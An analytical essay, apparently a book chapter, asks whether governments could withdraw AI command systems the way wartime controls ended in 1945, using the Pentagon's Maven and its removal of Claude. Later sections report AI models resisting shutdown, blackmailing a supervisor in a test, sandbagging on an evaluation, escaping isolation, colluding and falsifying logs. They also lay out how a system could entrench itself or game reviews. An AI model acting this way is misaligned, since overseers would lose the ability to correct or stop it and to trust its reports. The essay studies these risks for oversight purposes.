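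Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, reran the test with the same data but separated years of economic growth from years of decline. They no longer found a ratchet over the full period, but they did find one when they left out the early years of the Depression. They also found that cuts in defense spending raised transfers more in years of growth than in years of decline, and concluded that postwar prosperity had amplified the effect of the war.

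That conclusion relies on a rule that counts a year as a boom only if output grew by more than 1.5 percent. Official GDP fell in 1945, 1946 and 1947, so the rule places the largest defense cuts in the data in a slump, even though private business was growing faster than ever. The result for good years must therefore come mostly from later and smaller cuts. It may be correct for those, but it provides little evidence of how the boom of 1946 affected the legacy of the Second World War.

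### Authority that nobody counts

Higgs has never accepted spending as an adequate test. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network), he replies to skeptical economists that a government's scope and power do not leave the kind of numerical record they are used to. A cross-country study, O'Reilly and Powell's *War and the growth of government* (2015), partly supports him. It found that wars between 1965 and 2010 permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. Few of those wars involved a mobilization like that of the 1940s, so the finding is suggestive at best for 1945.

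His reply also makes the theory harder to disprove. If spending returns to its old path, a defender can always say that authority did not, and historians have to judge that claim case by case. Higgs accepts this burden and proposes tracing particular powers from one crisis to the next through statutes, court decisions and the private papers of the people involved. This is slower than running a regression, but the 1917 law on gold suggests that it can find things a regression would miss.

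The economist Warren Samuels objected that Higgs's explanation depends on a particular ideological view of law and the economy. He thought Higgs misunderstood how far economic command and control extends and neglected other explanations. The end of steel allocation may illustrate his point. After August 1945, the mills could choose their own customers because the government enforced their property rights and contracts. On this view, decontrol replaced one set of legal rules with another, so it is misleading to say that government simply shrank. Samuels has a point about treating government as a single quantity that goes up and down. But decontrol did change who decided where steel went, since a refrigerator maker who had been legally barred from buying it could now bargain for it.

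Another objection is that government also grew in countries that stayed out of the wars. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914.

Sweden is consistent with Higgs's basic model, in which government grows even without crises and crises add to that growth. It is harder to reconcile with his stronger suggestion that, without crises, the ordinary growth might eventually have stopped. Sweden also makes it less certain how much of the growth in American pensions depended on the war, since voters in a peaceful country wanted pensions too.

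### Inertia or the Soviet Union

The main rival explanation for the regrowth after 1948 is that the United States faced a new enemy. The timing strongly supports this explanation for the number of soldiers. The armed forces shrank rapidly after 1945, and Congress let the draft lapse. The forces grew again and the draft returned only as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and the largest increase followed the outbreak of war in Korea. If institutional inertia had been responsible, the forces should have stayed large after 1945 as officers and contractors defended their positions.

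This explanation is less complete for 1947, when the forces were nearly five times their prewar size and the Korean War was still three years away. Many of those soldiers were occupying Germany and Japan as a result of winning the war, not because of inertia or a Soviet attack.

The atomic program is harder to classify because its size did not simply follow the threat, and it did not only grow. The United States started the program for fear of a German bomb but kept it after Germany surrendered. According to Hall and Yonk's *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (2025), Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall treat it as the product of two compounded crises, Nazi Germany and then a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, three years after Congress had given the American program a permanent home, so Congress may have acted from fear of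 a future Soviet bomb but could not have been responding to an existing one. Coyne and Hall's paper, *The Nuclear Ratchet*, also covers the later reduction of the arsenal, which began in the mid-1960s, during the Cold War.

The effect of outside threats may also be hard to separate from the ratchet effect, even in principle. Hall and Yonk describe a study of American and Chinese foreign policy since the 1970s in which each country's expansion serves as a crisis for the other. If the same was true of the United States and the Soviet Union, American rearmament helped to produce the threat that justified the next round of rearmament. Rivals that provoke each other in this way have fewer quiet periods in which either government might cut back.

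The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 provides a rough test of how much the Soviet threat explains. The American armed forces shrank by about a third over the following decade, as one would expect if the threat had determined their size. But the CIA, the National Security Council and the Department of Defense all remained, and the government found new work for them. The threat seems to explain the size of the armed forces better than it explains the survival of these institutions.

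## Whether the conditions of 1945 would hold for AI command systems

The hopeful argument's fourth premise is that the conditions behind the reversal of 1945 would also hold if a government had given command functions to AI. Some evidence comes from 2026, when the US military used AI to find and rank targets in a war with Iran and, in the same months, removed one company's model from its networks.

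### Advice, limits and objectives

Delegation to software comes in degrees. Software that only advises leaves the decision to a commander, who can ignore the advice. A commander can also let software act on its own within limits, for instance by allowing an air defense system to shoot down any drone over a certain harbor until midnight. Delegation goes furthest when software chooses the forces' objectives or decides which units go where. An officer can stop taking advice and rely on his own judgment, but a government can take back the choice of objectives only if it has a staff that can plan a campaign.

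The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a program that the Pentagon started in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes roughly these steps in a strike:

1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar returns and other data on one map. The American command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 sources in 2024.
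2. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels.
3. A user picks a target. Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Maven also uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command was using Maven by March 2026. CSIS puts the number of users at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolates that figure from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

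All of this is advice. Palantir maintains that Maven makes no lethal decisions and that people choose and approve the targets, according to Income Magazine's *Pentagonul adoptă sistemul AI al Palantir ca program oficial al armatei americane*, citing Reuters. The company has an obvious interest in that description, but an outside study supports it. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, Probasco (2024) calls it a decision-support system and describes a chain of command that approves strikes.

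Human approval can become cursory when there are many decisions to approve. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. A team of 20 people working only on these decisions would have 72 seconds for each one. Some bad targets take only a moment to reject, but at that pace an officer who nominally takes the system's advice might be doing little more than setting its limits.

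There is less evidence that AI systems have been given more than an advisory role. Probasco calls Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon's most important AI policy. In 2026 the Pentagon rejected a supplier's ban on using its model for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and insisted on the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Officials wanted to keep the option, but their refusal is not evidence that they had already used it.

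The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also reports that in the first six months of its office platform, GenAI.mil, personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Most of these agents presumably do clerical work, and one official complained in September of being unable to build agents on the platform at all. Maven ranks aircraft and suggests courses of action, which bears on where forces should go, but a person still makes the choice. The withdrawals that have happened therefore concern advice, which should be the easiest kind of authority to take back.

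### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the only language model on the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to remove those limits, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

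Officials disagreed about how hard it would be to replace Anthropic's products. One said that rival models "are just behind" for specialized government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected the alternatives the Pentagon was already adopting to ease the transition, according to MeriTalk. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in March that even starting to replace the Anthropic products in use in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

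The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, which moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces these changes and notes that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors then had to look for Claude inside products they had bought from other companies, where it might not be obvious.

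On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October an official told the BBC that all use had stopped. That was 220 days after the original order and more than five weeks past its deadline.

*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, includes a different account from other people familiar with the matter. They said the department was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They also described Claude as part of Maven, though it is unclear whether that was still true that week. Both accounts could be true if Claude was still used in the remaining 10 percent, but "months ago" is hard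 to accept without more detail. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former defense official, took the delay as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

The War Production Board had revoked most of its orders in about two weeks, and firms could then just stop obeying them. But Claude was a working part of other software, so someone had to find it, replace it and make sure that whatever depended on it still worked.

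The work passed to other models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, rather than back to people. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, though as a senior official defending the change he was unlikely to say otherwise. He concluded that the Pentagon should never again depend on a single model.

The government also did not reduce what it was willing to delegate. It objected to Anthropic's limits on use, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that such limits could count as a supply-chain risk even without hostile intent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge had sided with Anthropic in a related case in August. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert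 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If it wins, a court could require agencies to undo some of the removal.

The case is still fairly good evidence that a government can replace one AI system with another. A government ordered a particular AI system out of its classified networks, went to war the next day, and by its own account finished the removal in a little over seven months. Replacement might be enough if the problem were a defect in one model, the new model did not share the defect, and the old model did not resist. The case is poor evidence that a government could do without such models, because the Pentagon never tried to.

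Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir soon took its place, and the project grew. Google has since agreed to supply its technology for classified networks.

Probasco reports one small case in which withdrawing software probably did return work to people. Operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. They could do this without an order from Washington, but they had to recognize a wrong answer and know how to carry on without the software.

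### The threat, the users and the voters

The surrender of Germany and Japan removed the reason for most of what the wartime agencies did. A ceasefire might also remove the reason for some uses of AI. An army that has stopped bombing does not need AI to generate 1,000 targets a day, and a commander who had let software fire on its own during a missile attack could cancel that permission when the attacks stopped.

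But the Pentagon also adopted AI for purposes other than the war with Iran. Its AI strategy of January 2026 serves standing aims that include deterring China, as Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May, and deterrence has no date of victory. Stanley also used the Iran war to argue for expansion, saying that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare worked but how to extend it to more than three million users across the department.

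Withdrawal would be harder still if a rival kept its own systems. In 1945 the defeated powers had no armies left to exploit American demobilization, but a government that gave up fast targeting unilaterally would worry about an enemy that still had it. The end of a war might therefore cancel some emergency permissions but would probably leave the advisory systems in place. Withdrawal is still possible, since Japan's controls ended without a victory and the Pentagon phased out Claude while its forces were still using it against Iran.

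In 1945 the people inside the wartime state also wanted to return to civilian life. AI command systems have no exact equivalent, and the closest are the officers and analysts who use Maven and the engineers who build it. Some of them have been unhappy. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps were at first skeptical that AI would help artillery. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C". If AI took over more of their planning, staff officers might also want that work back because it is the interesting part of their job.

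Other complaints amount to requests for better AI. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Another now refuses to look at any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. Probasco found that company employees were proud to work with the corps and excited to join its missions abroad. In 1945 and 1946, soldiers marched to get out of the Army. A comparable movement among Maven's users is hard to imagine, and this condition seems the least likely of the six to hold.

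Voters also felt the war directly in 1945, through absent sons, ration books and jobs in munitions plants. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, or about $7 per American. Few people would notice if that spending disappeared. Much of the work is also secret, and the software's mistakes usually harm foreigners.

A disaster could quickly turn the public against AI command systems. If Americans learned that an unchecked recommendation had led to a strike on a hospital or on their own troops, they might demand withdrawal in a way that no budget figure would prompt. Use of the same tools for surveillance at home would affect them more directly. But this pressure would depend on an accident and on the public finding out about it, while families in 1945 knew without an investigation that someone was away from home. Voters might even feel more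 burdened by withdrawing AI than by keeping it, if the military had to recruit people to replace it.

### From temporary money to a permanent program

As late as 2024, Maven had something like an expiry clause, because most of its funding came from temporary, experimental sources. Probasco thought its long-term prospects were unclear. Without new funding, the 18th Airborne Corps would have stopped developing its version.

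On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition that appears as such in the Pentagon's budget. In his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Feinberg promised "stable funding and resourcing". The move "locks in long-term use" of the software, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report reprinted by The Business Standard. Maven used to depend on its supporters to keep it going, but it would now continue unless its opponents acted to end it.

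Some of the protection that existed in 1945 remains. Congress still approves funding every year, and at least one small wartime body closed in 1945 because its funding ran out. Contracts and software licenses also expire. Software can enforce a time limit more strictly than a statute can. For example, a commander could permit an air defense system to fire on its own only until midnight, after which someone would have to renew the permission.

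The annual vote is a weak check, though, because Maven's funding is a small part of the defense budget, and few members of Congress would hold up the whole budget over it. The AI rules Probasco lists are the Pentagon's own directives and memoranda, which officials can rewrite without a vote. Deadlines that officials set for themselves are not much firmer. The deadline for removing Claude slipped by about a month because someone reissued a memo, much as Truman extended the life of a board that was supposed to close.

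### Twenty people or two thousand

When the Army discharged a soldier in 1945, the government saved his pay and an employer could gain a worker. Withdrawing AI could have the opposite effect, because the military might need more soldiers to do the same work. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003. Many regard the larger cell as the most efficient in US military history.

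Taken at face value, this means a headquarters without Maven would need about 1,980 more people to keep up. At an assumed $150,000 each per year, they would cost nearly $300 million annually. Adding that many people at each of eight headquarters would cost about as much per year as the whole 2027 request for Maven and its companion system.

The comparison is somewhat doubtful, because the 20 people were in exercises that end with live fire at practice targets, while the 2,000 were fighting a war. Probasco does not say how many targets either cell handled. She also does not name her interviewees, who included people who had built the system. The figure of 20 seems to leave out the contractors' engineers who worked alongside the soldiers, and the staff of at least 21 companies that took part in the development. Computers, satellites and communications also improved over the 20 years between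 the two cases, so AI cannot account for the whole difference.

Much of the saving in staff may come from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software did only the collecting, each analyst could do about 33 times as much analysis, and about 60 people could do the work of 2,000. Cukor was speaking loosely, and AI probably does part of the collecting too. But a government that kept the shared map and gave up only the AI's recommendations might need a few dozen extra people in each headquarters instead of a few thousand.

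The loss of speed would also depend on which models the government withdrew. In a book on Project Maven that CSIS cites, an unnamed official credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. On those figures, a headquarters that lost only its language model would work at a fifth of its former speed. If it also lost image recognition, and the two gains multiply, it would work at a fiftieth. The official came from an agency that ran part of the project, so both numbers may be too high.

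The number of extra staff also depends on what the military still wants to do. After a real peace, it might accept far fewer targeting decisions, and then it could drop AI without hiring anyone. The War Production Board's steel allocations needed no replacement because the government no longer wanted to allocate most steel. A government would need many more staff if it wanted to give up AI and still be able to fight at the same speed, which is likely if the threat remains. Whether the fallback is adequate therefore depends partly on whether the threat has ended.

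### Who would still know how

Money would not be enough if nobody remembered how to do the work. In 1945 refrigerator makers still knew how to design and make refrigerators, because the government had taken over only the allocation of their steel. An AI command system does the staff's work, so the staff may stop practicing it.

Many officers serving in 2026 learned to plan before Maven existed. The Army is also building Maven into its existing training, with help from instructors at its Command and General Staff College. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army) describes plans for a standard eight-hour operator course. That is too short to teach someone to run a headquarters, so the Army must expect students to learn that elsewhere.

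The older tools may disappear faster than the people. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps has ordered its units to use a new app for situation reports that will run inside Maven. A headquarters that stopped using Maven would lose its reporting tools as well as the AI's advice, unless someone rebuilt the old systems or separated the reporting tools from the AI.

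Military staff could also lose the skills to work without AI. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that the slow part of removing Claude is retraining the people who rely on it. They were retraining to use a different model, which should be easier than learning to work without one. A lieutenant who joins now and plans every exercise with Maven may be helping to run a headquarters in 15 years, having never planned any other way.

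None of this measures how fast such skills fade. A government could find out by having its staffs occasionally plan without the software, which would also help preserve the skills. Of the six conditions, the fallback is probably the one a government can do most about in advance, but it would have to pay for people and tools that look redundant while the AI works well.

### Managers with other careers

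Many War Production Board officials could return to private firms, although their backgrounds did not reliably predict whether they wanted controls to end. Some of the companies involved in Maven are also free to leave. Anthropic had annual revenue of $14 billion, so it could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms and risk losing a contract worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon had threatened to cancel, but it still sued to overturn the ban.

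Maven's management has become more settled. In 2024 the project had no experienced program office, and some companies worked on it at a loss. In August 2026 the Pentagon appointed a new program director, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Feinberg had also asked Michael to consider giving Maven a "permanent home" in an office for joint command and control, the plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. Probasco recommends that the military train and promote officers who understand operations, software and contracting. That would probably produce a better system, but also officers whose promotions had depended on it.

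Palantir has even more at stake, since the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. The large manufacturers of 1945 expected to do well once the board's controls were gone, whereas Palantir earns money from Maven only while the Pentagon keeps using it. The Pentagon can limit Palantir's influence by overruling it, as it did with Anthropic in 2026. But it could overrule Anthropic because competitors had agreed to take over the work. If a government wanted to stop using AI for command, no supplier would have the same reason to help.

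## What changes if the AI system resists withdrawal

The officers, managers and company with a stake in Maven could all make it harder to withdraw, but a government has ordinary ways of overruling people. The argument from 1945 also assumes that the thing a government withdraws will do nothing to prevent its own removal. That was obviously true of steel allocation, but it might not be true of a misaligned AI system.

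### Agencies that argued for delay

Wartime agencies resisted demobilization. Bowles campaigned to keep price ceilings, and the armed services fought Nelson's plan to restart civilian production early. Much of the evidence about the OPA's performance also comes from its own quarterly reports, which defended price control.

But these agencies could do little more than persuade. The OPA depended on Congress for money and on inspectors and lawyers to enforce its price ceilings, and any of those employees could resign or complain to a newspaper. It was also not the only source of information, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics measured prices separately and shoppers could see whether the butcher had meat. To keep controlling prices after the law lapsed, officials would have needed judges willing to enforce expired rules.

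An army would be a harder case because soldiers who refuse to disband have weapons, but the American soldiers of 1945 wanted to go home.

### What a misaligned system could do

The planning system described earlier learns to favor plans under which casualties go unreported. If it also compiles the reports on how well its plans work, the minister who reviews it will see few casualties and renew its authority. The system stays in use without disobeying an order to stop, because nobody sees a reason to give one.

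A system could also behave well to avoid removal, and change only when removal was near. Its good record would then be a poor guide to what it would do at that point. Or it could make itself hard to remove by recommending that headquarters retire their older reporting tools and move planners to other jobs. Each recommendation could be sensible on its own, but a minister who wanted to withdraw the system five years later would find few people able to take over.

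The usual reason for expecting such behavior is that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it is still running. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a version of this claim, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the assumptions behind it. Imagine an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or try to stop people from pressing it. By its own goals, it scores 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone shuts it down. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 90 percent chance that someone presses it, so its expected score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. If interfering lowers the chance to 50 percent, its expected score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. It will therefore interfere, and would still do so if interfering took any amount less than 2.4 off its score.

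The result depends on the agent caring only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad also points out that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. His dog would rather eat the things it finds on walks, but it drops them when he asks. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running unless someone tells it to stop. That is possible, but the developers of such a system would have succeeded in an important respect, and a government would still have to find out whether its own system behaved this way.

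*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, describes a proposal to reverse a system's incentive to resist shutdown by making shutdown its main goal and useful work its secondary one. A system too weak to defeat its containment could not shut itself down, so it would do the work, while one strong enough to defeat it would shut itself down. Armed forces might not want this in an air defense system, because it could switch itself off during an attack.

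### When people protect a harmless system

If a minister's order to withdraw an AI system stalls, the system is not necessarily the cause. After the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude, some military users were slow to comply and others prepared to return to it once the dispute ended, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). They thought it was better than the alternatives. None of them described the model as doing anything to stay in use.

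The Pentagon overcame this resistance by ordinary means. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the memo of 6 March allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative, and that only the chief information officer could grant one. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, so a little of the work returned to people. Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor, thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon says it finished the whole removal in a little over seven months.

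The same methods would work on the human supporters of a misaligned system but not on the system itself. Resistance from the system could look like resistance from its supporters, with favorable reports, unhappy users and missed deadlines in both cases. A misaligned system might not have to recruit supporters, because people who found it useful would sincerely argue for keeping it. To tell the two cases apart, a government would need information about the system's performance that the system had not produced or edited.

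### Experiments on shutdown

Thorstad summarizes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown came before everything else.

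Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. The resistance disappeared when they explained either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result. That is only partly reassuring for military use, since wartime orders are often unclear.

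*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this ambiguity. The researchers took recordings of software work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted a request to stop and noted what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, using six wordings of the request at each point, for a total of 63,000 tests.

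Models failed to stop when asked to in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' sessions and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a headquarters told 1,000 agents to stop and 1.4 percent carried on, someone would have to find those 14 and cut them off. In the developers' sessions, about three-fifths of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

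The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench and two smaller experiments without a signature check. In one, the researchers hid 32 fake stop requests in files that each model read during its work.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
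| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An enemy might forge a message to stop an army's software, so a military system should require proof that an order to stop is genuine. But a misaligned system could use that requirement as an excuse to keep running. In 38.6 percent of the responses that failed to stop on Terminal-Bench, the model described the request as suspicious, and few of those models had used the check available to them.

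These low failure rates measure only whether a model obeys a request it has already received. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, not ones the models might have acquired in training. An earlier Anthropic experiment, which Thorstad describes, did give a model the chance to prevent a shutdown. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The experimenters wrote both the shutdown plan and the affair into the scenario, so the result shows that a model can behave this way but not how often one would.

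### Systems that recognize a test

Testing is less informative if a system can tell when it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research published a study of "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information and deliberately performing badly. They trained models to reason about written rules against such behavior, then tested them in 26 set-ups covering more than 180 environments, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini.

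The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested, though it is uncertain how much. The researchers measured simple covert acts because they thought these models were not yet capable of elaborate schemes.

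O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a result from the same collaboration that bears more directly on withdrawal. The researchers gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that they would delete high-scoring models. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. O'Brien also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognized evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor recognized them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions.

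If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six freely available models and found patterns that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance, though these might partly reflect differences in style between exam questions and real conversations. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

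Suppose a misaligned system recognizes 80 percent of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in half of the others. It would pass any single test 90 percent of the time but ten unrelated tests in a row only about 35 percent of the time, so repeated testing would catch most such systems. It would not catch a system that behaved well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, but that system would also behave well in much of its real work. A government could exploit this by holding unannounced withdrawal drills, so that the real order looked like another drill.

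### The Hugging Face incident

An unplanned incident in July 2026 provided evidence. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and notes that the models were running under reduced safeguards.

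According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned work.

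The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed. This is more worrying than the break-in for a government deciding whether to keep a system, because a reviewer would rely on such records.

Two METR staff and a researcher from another organization spent six days investigating at OpenAI, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation were trying to pass a test, not resisting shutdown. Many of those agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know, and the attack then wound down.

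OpenAI's control of the network did not help until the company understood what was happening. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a report on the company's findings, says the behavior emerged in May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

OpenAI later disclosed an episode that did involve shutdown, reported in IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026). An internal model assisting a researcher read in a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up a job to restart itself but dropped the idea, saved handover notes and warned the researcher. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard this as misalignment, but said a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents worse. A single episode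 cannot establish how often other models would cooperate as this one did.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI also paused training of its own models twice in 2026. In August it paused training of its Astra model for two weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in an interview quoted by the blog thezvi that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In September the company paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

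In late September OpenAI also called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", among other things.

No model is known to have obstructed any of these decisions. A model needs chips, electricity and a network connection, and a developer that controls them can cut them off without the model's cooperation. This is good evidence that developers could still withdraw misaligned systems in 2026. But their control was not complete. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed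 all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easy case in one respect, because it failed its tests. If it had recognized them and behaved well, the results would have been misleadingly good, and OpenAI would not have had this reason to hold it back. The company's decision is therefore evidence only of how a developer responds to a bad result.

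### From a company to an army

OpenAI withheld a model despite commercial pressure. It was competing closely with Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But customers had never had the withheld version, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. A defense ministry would be taking away a system that its headquarters already used, perhaps with nothing to replace it.

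Armed forces have some advantages over a company in withdrawing an AI system, because they do not answer to investors and an officer can order a technician to unplug a server. But their software may run on ships, at forward bases and in contractors' data centers, and it may have backups designed to keep it working after an enemy cuts its power or communications. Those backups would also make it harder for their own government to switch off. Removing Claude was slow even though it was not hiding.

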